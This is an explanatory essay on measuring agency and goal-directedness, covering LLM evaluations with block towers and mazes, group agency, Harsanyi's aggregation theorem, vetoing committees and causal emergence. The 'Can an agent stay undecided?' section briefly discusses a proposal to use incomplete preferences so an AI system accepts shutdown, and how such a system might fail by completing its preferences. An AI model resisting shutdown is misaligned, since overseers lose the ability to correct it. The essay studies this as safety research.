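Barandiaran and colleagues, who proposed the original conditions, believe that a system's identity cannot come from an observer. They could reply that a cell's boundary differs from the stick's because the cell makes and repairs its own membrane. Abel and colleagues say their argument does not rest on boundaries alone, since the other three conditions also depend on the frame. But the cell's metabolism is also relevant to its goals, because a cell that swims the wrong way may starve, whereas failing to convince anyone has no effect on a rock. So even if several frames are possible, they may not be equally good.

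Abel and colleagues describe the choice of frame as arbitrary but hope to find principles for choosing one, perhaps by how well it predicts or explains. They have not yet defined a frame mathematically or proved their claim. In physics, speed depends on a frame of reference, but this is harmless because a simple rule converts the speed measured from a platform into the speed measured from a train. There is no such rule for agency, so two observers with different frames may be unable to tell whether they disagree about the system or only about the frame.

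### Language models that build towers

Once researchers have fixed a task and a way to score it, they can measure goal-directedness in a particular system. A low score could still mean either of two things. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may be indifferent to cheese, or it may want the cheese but have a poor sense of smell. To tell these apart in language models, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare each model with what its own abilities should allow:

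GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ is the average score of random choices, and R_c is the score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A value of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, even if its score is low.

The models stacked simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could measure any block as often as it liked. Each measurement was typically off by 10% of the block's height, or 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block. Averaging 16 measurements of that block would reduce the error to 0.2 cm. Two random blocks make a tower 15 cm high on average. If a model should reach 17 cm given its measuring ability, but builds a 16 cm tower, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

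To estimate R_c, Everitt and colleagues tested the abilities separately. They asked the model only to estimate the height of a block, recorded its errors, and simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder that made errors of the same size but always chose the two blocks it judged tallest. A second task required two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, the model also had to build the towers step by step, while 20% of its actions changed at random and 20% of the replies it received contained an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The fourth task combined all these demands.

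The experiments tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may have reached it within the margin of error. Models usually failed by taking too few measurements. Most estimated heights fairly well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was a step towards building something. Prompts designed to motivate them helped only a little. Developers have since released far more capable models, so the results are more useful for assessing the method than for assessing current systems.

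The method assumes that a model which can do each step can also do all of them together. But this also requires keeping track of several steps at once, and a model that can't do so would seem less goal-directed than it is. Everitt and colleagues report that goal-directedness is distinct from the decline in performance that comes with longer inputs, which rules out one version of this explanation for low scores. They also left out runs in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps. Excluding these runs, which came mostly from the smaller models, may have made those models look more goal-directed than they were.

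They compared the measure with a more direct test of persistence. A model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, which collapsed at a certain height, and the researchers observed whether the model started again. Psychologists use similar tests on people, but persistence is harder to interpret in a language model, which may repeat an action because it is stuck in a loop.

### The useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in grid mazes. The model was given the whole maze as text and chose one move at a time. It made more mistakes in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model's moves depended on the layout of the maze rather than, for example, on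 a habit of moving right.

The researchers then added a locked door and a key. The model picked up the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key.

The model mostly passes an informal version of the test in *Discovering Agents*. When picking up the key no longer served a purpose, the model did it far less often. It still did so 17% of the time, which looks more like an association between keys and mazes than pursuit of the goal. In a third kind of maze, with two equally short routes, the model took the one with a useless key on it about two thirds of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% in identical mazes without a key, but with about 100 runs of each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

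Arghal and colleagues doubt that a system's goals can be determined from its behaviour alone. A model may fail because it lacks an ability, or do what its developers want only because this serves some other goal. They also summarise *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025), which argues that behavioural measures work poorly when goals are vague or coarse, when there is uncertainty, and in settings with several agents.

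They therefore looked inside the model with *probes*, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's activity contained more of the map and the longer plans before it reasoned about its next move, and more about that move afterwards. The model's actions broadly fitted the recovered map, so some moves that look like mistakes in the real maze may make sense given the goal's position on that map.

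A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. A stronger test would be to alter the activity that represents the goal's position while leaving the maze unchanged. If the model then navigated around walls to the wrong square, that would be evidence that this activity was directing its behaviour.

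## When do several agents add up to one agent?

The tests in agent foundations check whether a single system pursues a goal. A group can fail such a test even if all its members pass, because consistent individuals can form a group that contradicts itself.

### Consistent people, inconsistent majority

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo vote on whether P is true, whether Q is true, and whether both are.

| | P | Q | P and Q |
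|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A majority can accept P, accept Q and reject "P and Q" even though no member has made a mistake in logic. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, describes three judges who must grant a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant was forced to confess. One judge finds only that the evidence was inadmissible, another finds only that the confession was forced, and the third finds neither. If they vote on the retrial itself, the appellant gets one by two votes to one. If they vote on each ground separately, both grounds fail and there is no retrial.

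Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that accept any combination of consistent opinions, count all members equally, and settle each statement by the same rule, using only the members' opinions on that statement. No such procedure always gives a complete and consistent set of group judgments. They argue that a group that wants to act as one agent should stop settling each statement separately. It could vote only on the premises, P and Q, and deduce the rest. Ann, Ben and Cleo would then jointly accept "P and Q", although only Ann believes it.

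This makes the group consistent but gives its members less control. As Moen summarises the argument, the group has to form judgments that few or perhaps none of its members hold, so we must attribute them to the group itself. For example, suppose three members vote on three premises and each rejects a different one. Every premise passes by two votes to one, so the group concludes that all three are true, even though no member believes this.

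Members can try to regain control by voting strategically. If Ben votes against P as well as Q, then P fails and the group rejects "P and Q", as Ben himself does. Someone who looked only at the group's judgments could not explain this result. *Accounting for groups* makes a related objection using data on a powerful international regulatory board. The board's judgments can violate each of List and Pettit's conditions in ways that the behaviour of individuals easily explains. These objections cast doubt on whether we need a group agent to explain how a group reaches consistent judgments, but they leave open whether a group can be consistent.

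### Harsanyi's theorem

A group hardly seems to act on behalf of its members if it reaches a conclusion that they all reject. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi worked out what follows if a group never goes against a preference that all its members share. He derived his aggregation theorem from three premises.

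- Each member ranks gambles as well as certain outcomes, and ranks them by their expected utility.
- The group does the same, with a utility function of its own.
- If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. If at least one member prefers the first gamble and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first.

For two members, A and B, it follows that

U_group = w_A U_A + w_B U_B

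where w_A and w_B are positive weights. (One can also add a constant, which makes no difference to any choice.)

Suppose Ann and Ben are planning a holiday. Staying at home is worth 0 to both. The beach is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben, and the mountains are worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Ben. Let the group's utility be 0 for staying at home, w_A for the beach and w_B for the mountains. A lake is worth 0.3 to Ann and 0.6 to Ben. Both are therefore indifferent between the lake and a lottery with a 30% chance of the beach, a 60% chance of the mountains and a 10% chance of staying at home. By the last premise the group must be indifferent too, so the lake is worth 0.3w_A + 0.6w_B to the group. A similar lottery fixes the group's utility for any other destination.

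Other ways of combining utilities break one of the premises. Ann and Ben might prefer to multiply their utilities, so that an outcome that leaves either of them with nothing scores zero. The lake then scores 0.18 and the lottery scores 0, because every result of the lottery gives at least one of them nothing. If we improve the lottery slightly, to a 32% chance of the beach and a 62% chance of the mountains, both of them prefer it to the lake, but the group still chooses the lake. Someone who cares about fair results may take this as a reason to reject the premises, but anyone who accepts them has to add the utilities.

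The theorem gives some support to Watson's practice of adding up the frustration of the parts, because other ways of combining their goals can conflict with every part's goals at once. The support is limited because the theorem assumes preferences between gambles, which a ball on a slope doesn't have. The theorem also doesn't determine how much weight each part should get. In the four-unit network with an outside bias on unit 1, moving from ++−− to −−−− makes unit 1 worse off by 0.5 and each of the others better off by 1. This is an overall improvement if all units have equal weight, but a loss if unit 1 has more than six times the weight of each of the others.

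We also can't settle the weights by counting everyone equally. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten changes none of his choices, so we can't infer from his choices whether the mountains are worth 1 or 10 to him. If each person has a weight of 1, the group is indifferent between the beach and the mountains when the mountains are worth 1 to Ben, but strongly prefers the mountains when they are worth 10. To choose the weights, we need to compare how much something matters to Ann with how much it matters to Ben. Harsanyi thought that whether this comparison has an objective basis depends on how much factual information about the individuals is available.

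Harsanyi thought his theorem gave utilitarianism a new foundation. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount that Amartya Sen found it hardly relevant to social ethics. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses what philosophers call the standard objection, that the utility numbers may have no connection with well-being. The objection matters less when the aim is only to predict what a group of agents will do, because the numbers then need only describe their choices.

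Differences in belief cause more trouble. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that the home team will win a match and Ben is 90% sure that it will lose. Both want to bet £10 against each other, but only because at least one of them is badly wrong. A group with a single set of beliefs has no reason to favour the bet. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore require the group to follow its members' shared preferences only when the members agree on the relevant probabilities. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its beliefs are a weighted average of their beliefs.

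### Committees with vetoes

Harsanyi's group can always rank one option against another, even when its members disagree. A group can instead refuse to trade one member's interests against another's, and change nothing unless everyone consents. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee of this kind ordering pizza, where one member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms.

| Pizza | Pepperoni lover | Mushroom lover |
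|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee will exchange a plain pizza for any of the others, but it refuses to trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. Economists call such preferences *incomplete*. An indifferent committee would be willing to make either trade.

The committee accepts a trade only if it benefits at least one member and harms none, so no series of trades can end where it began. This means nobody can exploit the committee by leading it through a series of trades and back to where it started, with less money. Theorists often argue that any agent without a utility function must be open to this kind of exploitation.

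Conversely, Wentworth argues that any system that chooses among finitely many options, and whose preferences never run in a circle, can be represented as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. The smallest number of members needed is the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is two for the pizza committee. His main example is a financial market. Two markets can have the same prices but different distributions of wealth among their traders, and so respond differently to the same offer. The traders will never all agree to redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between distributions. He suggests that a committee may also describe human behaviour, which likewise depends on its history, better than a single utility function does. The mathematics doesn't establish this hypothesis about people, because the members of such a committee need not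 correspond to anything inside the system.

A veto is an extreme case of Harsanyi's weighting. The committee approves a change only if it would be an improvement under every possible weighting of the members. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, cover the cases in between by representing a group with a set of weighted sums instead of a single one. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) allows individuals to be undecided as well, each with a set of utility functions. If we pick any one function from each person's set, the group must have a utility function that is essentially a weighted sum of those picked.

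### Trading away the veto

Four years later, Wentworth decided he had been wrong. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that the members of such a committee would do better to give up some of their vetoes, and that the committee would then act like a single agent with a utility function.

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
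| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy.

Suppose half the time they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. They have to decide in advance which swaps to allow. The table gives the average utility of each plan.

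| Plan | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 2 | 1.5 |
| Allow only mushroom to anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Allow only anchovy to pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Allow both | 2.5 | 2 |

While the two agents keep their vetoes, they refuse both swaps. If each gives up one veto, each gains half a point. They then have pepperoni instead of mushroom, and anchovy as often as before.

The exchange can fail if one kind of offer is more common. If the pair starts with anchovy three quarters of the time, allowing both swaps lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, so he will not sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a randomised contract in which John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with a probability of one third. The pair again has anchovy as often as before, and each member gains a quarter of a point.

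If both give up their vetoes, the pair ranks the pizzas in the order sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. A weighted sum of their utilities gives the same order as long as neither person's weight is more than twice the other's. So the contract makes the pair a group like Harsanyi's, with weights that depend on how they bargain.

It also involves a kind of delayed gratification for John, whose utility falls from 2 with mushroom to 1 with anchovy before rising to 3 with pepperoni. The pair's total utility rises at each step, from 3 to 4 to 5, so there is no delayed gratification if we score the two together.

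The argument applies only if the committee prefers one option to another and ranks neither of them against some third option. Here, the third option is anchovy, which the committee doesn't rank against mushroom or pepperoni. The 2019 committee does not meet this condition, because pepperoni and mushroom are the only pair it leaves unranked. A utility of 0 for plain, 1 for either topping alone and 2 for both toppings describes its choices well enough, if we read equal utilities as a reluctance to switch.

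The members must also be able to make binding agreements. Traders can do this, but the cells of a body cannot, so natural selection or some other process would have to complete the preferences for them. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge further weaknesses. Their members consider the future when they agree to the contract but not when they trade, and the contract may fail if they disagree about which offers are likely. Most economists deny that a single utility function can describe a real market. If they are right, Wentworth and Lorell conclude, someone could earn money by arranging the missing contracts.

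### Can an agent stay undecided?

This dispute matters to AI researchers because Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to make an AI system that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. If such a system had a reason to complete its preferences, the proposal could fail.

Petersen (2023) replies in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that an agent can avoid bad sequences of choices without completing its preferences. It needs to compare whole plans, reject any that is worse than another available plan, and follow any of the rest. In the table of plans, allowing both swaps is better for David and John than refusing both, so this agent would never refuse both. It doesn't have to rank the other three plans, because choosing one of them over another is better for one man and worse for the other.

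The two sides make different assumptions about what an agent does when it has no preference. Wentworth and Lorell's committee refuses the trade, which blocks the route to pepperoni, while Petersen's agent may accept it. Petersen compares this agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off toward the water, we can predict where it will end up, but this does not mean it now prefers water.

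This answer is convincing for an agent that knows which choices it may face. For an agent that meets options it had never considered, Petersen proves only that its behaviour will never come to look as if it had ranked all the options, though it may come to look as if it had ranked some. The answer is also less useful to a committee whose members have real vetoes, because they would still have to agree on a plan and keep to it, which is much like signing a contract.

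### Subagents as rows and columns

All these theories start from what the members want, but *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) starts from what they can do. It describes an agent by a table with a row for each of its possible actions, a column for each possible state of its environment, and the resulting outcome in each cell. Formally, a *Cartesian frame* consists of a set of actions A, a set of environments E, and a function that assigns an outcome to every pair. We choose how to divide the world into agent and environment, and each division gives a different frame.

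Suppose Alice and Bob stand at either end of a sofa that is too heavy for one person. In Alice's frame, Bob is part of the environment.

| | Bob lifts | Bob rests |
|---|---|---|
| Alice lifts | sofa moves | sofa stays |
| Alice rests | sofa stays | sofa stays |

Alice can guarantee that the sofa stays where it is, but not that it moves. If we treat her and Bob as one agent, Bob's choice becomes part of that agent's action. Three of the four combinations of their choices leave the sofa where it is, so they count as one action. The team's frame therefore has two rows, "sofa moves" and "sofa stays", and the team can guarantee either outcome. This gives the team an option that neither member has, whereas a voting rule chooses among the same options that the voters rank.

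Alice is a *multiplicative* subagent of the team, because the team's actions are combinations of hers and Bob's. Garrabrant and colleagues also use "subagent" for someone who has made a commitment. If Alice promises not to rest, her frame loses its bottom row, and the Alice who has promised is an *additive* subagent of the Alice who has not. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* describes an additive subagent as having fewer options and a multiplicative one as having less refined options. Every subagent relation is a combination of these two.

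The definition is precise but does not always distinguish the part from the whole. In an example from *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, Alice can choose cake, choose pie, or let Bob decide. She is a subagent of the team she forms with Bob, which can choose either cake or pie. If she commits to deciding for herself, Bob's choice no longer affects the outcome, so the columns of her table become identical and merge. The resulting table has two rows, cake and pie, and is the same as the team's table. The team is therefore also a subagent of Alice. This is harmless for comparing sets of actions, but it means that we cannot use the subagent relation to determine which of two systems is more of an agent.

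Frames also leave out what agents want and what they expect. A frame can show that Alice and Bob could move the sofa together, but not whether they want to or whether either expects the other to help. Garrabrant and colleagues list probabilities as future work, and without them the framework cannot express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility.

### The case for a missing theory

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, thinks that nobody has yet found a good mathematical description of agents made of agents. *Hierarchical Agency* (Kulveit, 2024), written as a conversation with Anthropic's language model Claude, sets out three requirements for such a theory. It should treat a whole and its parts as the same kind of mathematical object, so that it applies equally to a department, a company and an economy. These objects should represent goals and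 beliefs. The theory should also be able to describe real situations, such as a conflict between levels or a whole that gains agency at the expense of its parts.

None of the theories above fully meets these standards. Harsanyi's group is the same kind of object as its members, but it can never go against all of them at once, although real organisations sometimes do. A committee with vetoes has incomplete preferences even though its members have complete ones, so it is a different kind of object from them. Kulveit regards Cartesian frames as a good attempt, but better suited to actions than to beliefs or goals.

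He counts a collective as an agent if it is useful to treat it as one, which is Dennett's test. The collective need not be more powerful than its members. For example, a university's Tea Appreciation Society can count as an agent made of students, although each student can do far more than the society can. His question therefore differs from Watson's, because the society can be described as an agent even if its members do no better as a result.

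Kulveit compares the present situation to the study of conflict before game theory. Generals, gamblers and moral philosophers all knew something about strategy, but few would have expected one branch of mathematics to cover it all. He hopes that a similar theory could express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts, or for a person's values to change in a way that is fair to all the person's desires. Such a theory might also help with AI systems, if parts of a system come to track different aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

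A reader replied that in economics, politics and psychology, mathematical models usually describe one part of a complex system, and researchers understand the whole by combining many tools. The doubt is reasonable, and there is little evidence either way so far. The comparison with game theory shows that such a theory could be valuable, but not that one exists. Few people are looking for one. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that the equivalent of five to ten full-time staff work on this and related questions, and lists Kulveit among them.

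### Pooling probabilities

One attempt that meets at least the requirement of using the same object at every level is by Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They describe an agent by the probabilities of the outcomes it brings about, on the view, which they take from Friston's theory, that an agent predicts the outcomes it favours. The group's probability for an outcome o is then

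P(o) = P_1(o)^β₁ × P_2(o)^β₂ × … / Z

where the weights β add up to 1 and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns this product into a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Since the result is another set of probabilities, the group can in turn be a member of a larger group. Many neural networks, including language models, combine the contributions of their parts in this way in their last layer.

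A member benefits from joining if the average of log P_i(o) is higher when the group chooses the outcome than when the member chooses alone. Suppose Ann goes to an Italian restaurant 90% of the time, a Thai one 9% and an Indian one 1%. Ben also goes to the Italian one 90% of the time, but the Thai one 1% and the Indian one 9%. With equal weights, the group goes to the Italian restaurant about 94% of the time and to each of the others about 3%. Ann's and Ben's averages both rise from −0.36 to −0.32. If they took turns choosing, both averages would fall to −0.45. Taking turns averages the members' probabilities, and Lee and colleagues prove that this can never benefit one member without harming another.

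With only two outcomes, no method of pooling along these lines helps everyone. Suppose Ann is more likely than Ben to go to the Italian restaurant, and the group's probability is somewhere in between. The group goes there less often than Ann would, which suits her only if she prefers the alternative. It also goes there more often than Ben would, which suits him only if he prefers the Italian restaurant. But then Ann would go there at most half the time and Ben at least half the time, which contradicts the assumption that Ann is more likely to go.

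A third outcome makes it possible for everyone to gain, but does not guarantee it. If Ann and Ben went to the Italian restaurant only 60% of the time, and divided the rest between the other two in the same proportions as before, the average would fall from −0.80 to −0.97 for both. In the successful case, they gain because they share a strong favourite and the group chooses it more often than either does alone. By the same measure, Ann would do best if she always ate at the Italian restaurant. This makes sense if her visits to other restaurants are mistakes, but not if she enjoys some variety, and the measure gives the same result in both cases.

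### Boundaries within boundaries

Lee and colleagues take the list of members as given. Friston's theory, active inference, offers a way to find them by looking for boundaries. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside, in the sense that

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

Once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the outside by looking inside. For a cell, the blanket would be its membrane, with receptors that carry influences in and channels or moving parts that carry them out. Blankets can be nested. Each cell in a tissue has its own, and the cells on the surface form a blanket around the whole tissue. In active inference, a system that keeps its blanket intact behaves as if it had a model of its surroundings and acted to avoid surprise. The same description would then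 apply to the cell, the tissue and the animal. Kulveit likes that the theory expresses everything as roughly the same type of thing, beliefs.

The four-unit network shows that something can have a Markov blanket without being an agent. Suppose the network moves with some randomness, so that the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−E). Unit 1 has links to units 2 and 3 but not to unit 4. Once we know the values of units 2 and 3, learning the value of unit 4 doesn't help us predict unit 1, so units 2 and 3 are a Markov blanket for unit 1. By the same reasoning every unit has a blanket, although nobody would call a single unit an agent. Whether the blanket exists also depends on what the observer measures. If the observer doesn't measure unit 2, the value of unit 4 does help predict unit 1, even when unit 3 is known.

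The example also shows that blankets and Watson's measure can give opposite results. The whole served its parts better after gaining links between units 1 and 4 and between units 2 and 3, which helped the network find its best states. But those links also removed the boundaries between the units, because every unit now influences every other directly and no unit has a blanket that leaves anything outside it.

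Even if a group has a blanket, we still have to find out what model the group as a whole is using. Waade and colleagues (2025) tried to do this by simulating a collective of active-inference agents, with one blanket around them all, that chose between gambling machines with unknown odds. They then estimated which single model would account for the collective's choices. Even in this simple task, the group's model did not follow from the members' models in any straightforward way.

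This suggests, as does the discursive dilemma, that one cannot infer a group's goals and beliefs from those of its members. It is weaker evidence that the group is an agent, because estimating the details of a group's model assumes that the group has one. With enough adjustable parameters, such a model might fit the choices of a group that was following a fixed voting rule. A better test would compare this model with models that have no goals, as Orseau and colleagues did with their triangle, and then change the odds to see which model predicts what the group does next.

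## Can information measures show that a group does more than its members?

Information theory offers tests of whether the state of a whole group gives information that its members' separate states do not. Unlike the study by Waade and colleagues, these tests do not assume that the group has a model, and they apply whether or not it has goals.

### Two coins and their exclusive-or

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins out of sight and writes down whether they landed differently. The note records the exclusive-or of the two tosses, the function that a small neural network learned in Watson's example. *Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Either coin alone gives 0 bits about the note, because the other coin is still equally likely to match it or differ. The two together give 1 bit, because they determine what the note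 says. Researchers call information that the parts give only jointly *synergy*.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcomes of its task. They use *partial information decomposition*, which divides what two sources, X₁ and X₂, reveal about a target Y into four amounts:

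I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source, as when two thermometers in a room agree. Each source alone provides the redundant amount and its own unique amount, so

synergistic = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + redundant

For the exclusive-or, this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 bit.

Most cases are less clear. Suppose the note records whether both coins landed heads. Each coin alone then gives 0.31 bits of information about the note, and the two together give 0.81. If we treat none of this information as redundant because the tosses are independent, the synergy is 0.19 bits. Another common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two coins' contributions, which is 0.31 bits here, and the synergy is then 0.50. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not determine which rule, parts, target or timescale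 to use. A reported amount of synergy therefore means little unless these choices are reported with it.

### When a coarser description carries more information

Synergy compares a whole with its parts. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, compares a detailed description of a system with a coarser one, and argues that causes can be stronger in the coarser one. His measure is *effective information*. To calculate it, one sets the system to each of its possible states equally often and records what happens next:

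EI = H(all effects) − average H(effects of one state)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the system ends up in many different states, and the second is large when a given state has unpredictable effects.

In one example, a system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves to any of those three at random, and from state 4 it stays where it is. All four outcomes are equally common, so the first term is 2 bits. The uncertainty is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits after each of the first three states and zero after the fourth, for an average of 1.19 bits. The effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

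Suppose we merge the first three states into one, called A. A always leads to A, and state 4 always leads to itself, so each state fully determines the next and the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls this kind of gain *causal emergence*. The detailed description distinguishes more states, but noise makes most of those distinctions useless for controlling what comes next.

The result depends heavily on the grouping. Merging state 1 with 2 and state 3 with 4 leaves only 0.08 bits. Hoel therefore searches all possible groupings for the one with the highest value.

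The best grouping can merge states that have different effects. In another of Hoel's examples, merging seven states with different patterns of movement into one raises the effective information from 0.81 bits to 1. The effect of setting the system to the merged state depends on which of the seven states it is in, and the formula assumes that each is equally likely. This is like testing a medicine that comes in two versions with different effects, and assuming that every patient is equally likely to get either.

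### Who chooses the interventions?

The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, objects that the gain comes from using different mixtures of states in the two calculations. If an experimenter sets the four detailed states equally often, the system is in A three quarters of the time. But in the calculation for the merged system, it is in A only half the time. Using the same mixture for both descriptions removes the gain.

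| How often the experimenter sets each state | Four states | Merged states |
|---|---|---|
| States 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| A half the time, state 4 half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Hoel's comparison, equal shares within each description | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |

This holds in general. Anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the merged state, so for a given mixture the detailed description is always at least as informative as the merged one.

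Hoel replies in *A primer on causal emergence* that a shared mixture would make causes at the higher level depend on irrelevant details. For example, to measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, one would have to count the arrangements of atoms that correspond to "up" and "down". A sensible experimenter would instead try each position equally often.

That is a good reason to test a switch in this way, but it doesn't show that the switch has any influence its atoms lack. The detailed description also reaches 1 bit in the second row of the table. Merging the states helps an experimenter find the interventions worth making. Hoel's own analogy supports this reading. He compares a coarse description to a code that sends messages reliably through a noisy channel, and such a code makes better use of the channel's capacity without increasing it.

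Hoel takes another criticism more seriously, that nobody has proved effective information is the best measure of causation. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, examined more than a dozen measures from philosophy, statistics, psychology and genetics, and found cases of causal emergence with all of them, so the effect doesn't depend on one formula. But they also prove that the measures are built from a few shared components, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated measures would be.

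Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, builds a new version of the theory from sufficiency, which is how reliably a cause produces its effect, and necessity, which is how unlikely the effect is without that cause. The entropy-based form of the new score equals the effective information divided by its largest possible value, log₂ of the number of states. For the four-state system, merging the first three states raises this score from 0.81/2 = 0.41 to 1/1 = 1.

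Hoel says that the gain no longer depends on using equal shares within each description. This is true of the example, where the score still rises from 0.41 to 0.81 with the mixture from the first row of the table. But both descriptions give 0.81 bits, and the score rises only because the divisor falls from 2 to 1. It rises for much the same reason that "rain this week" is a safer forecast than "rain at three on Tuesday". A reliable, coarse description is often more useful, and the score quantifies Potter and Mitchell's point about multiple realisability, but it does not answer Kim's objection.

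The two versions can give different answers about whether a system shows emergence. Suppose a system has eight states in two blocks of four, and moves at random within whichever block it starts in. Merging each block into one state leaves the effective information at 1 bit, so the old version detects no emergence, while the new score rises from 0.33 to 1. Hoel regards this as a failure of the old version. The new version is also limited, because it follows a single chosen path from fine to coarse descriptions. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extend it to the full range of scales and classify systems by whether their causal workings lie mostly at coarse or fine scales.

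### Gene networks, proteins and attention heads

Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025) applied one such measure, causal emergence, to models of gene networks. They trained the networks by association, as Pavlov trained dogs to respond to a bell, and found that causal emergence increased after training. This fits Watson's idea that learning can make a collection of parts more of a whole, but it does not test his measure, because a network's overall state can become more informative about its future without any reduction in the conflict between its genes. To attribute such an increase to association, researchers have to compare it with the change in networks that receive the same stimuli unpaired.

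The survey *Emergence* (2025) describes a study in which Klein and colleagues analysed the protein interaction networks of more than 1,800 species, with over eight million interactions in total. They generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. The pattern is suggestive, but the networks show only which proteins interact, not what the organism does. Biologists also know the proteins of some species much better than those of others, which could affect the comparison.

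An experiment on language models comes closer to linking synergy with function. Riedl and Rosas report that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured synergy between pairs of attention heads, the components a language model uses to combine information from different parts of a text. Synergy was concentrated in the middle layers, and networks with random weights did not show this pattern. Disabling the most synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones did. Because the researchers intervened on the heads, this is better evidence that synergy matters than a correlation would be. However, the experiment covered only pairs, and synergy among three or more heads could be quite different.

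### Ten agents and a hidden number

Groups of language models allow a more direct test, since each member can already act by itself. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether their total was too high or too low.

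The game is hard for agents that all react in the same way. If the total is 20 too high and each agent lowers its number by 5, the total drops by 50 and is now 30 too low. The group does better if some agents adjust while others hold still.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The first prompt gave only the rules. The second also gave every agent a persona, with an occupation, a personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

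He used two main tests for synergy. One measures how much the present guesses of two agents jointly reveal about their next guesses, beyond what each reveals alone. The other asks whether the group's error predicts its own next value better than the agents' separate contributions do:

Ψ = I(V_now; V_next) − Σ I(X_k,now; V_next)

where V is the group's error and X_k is the guess of agent k, relative to an equal share of the target.

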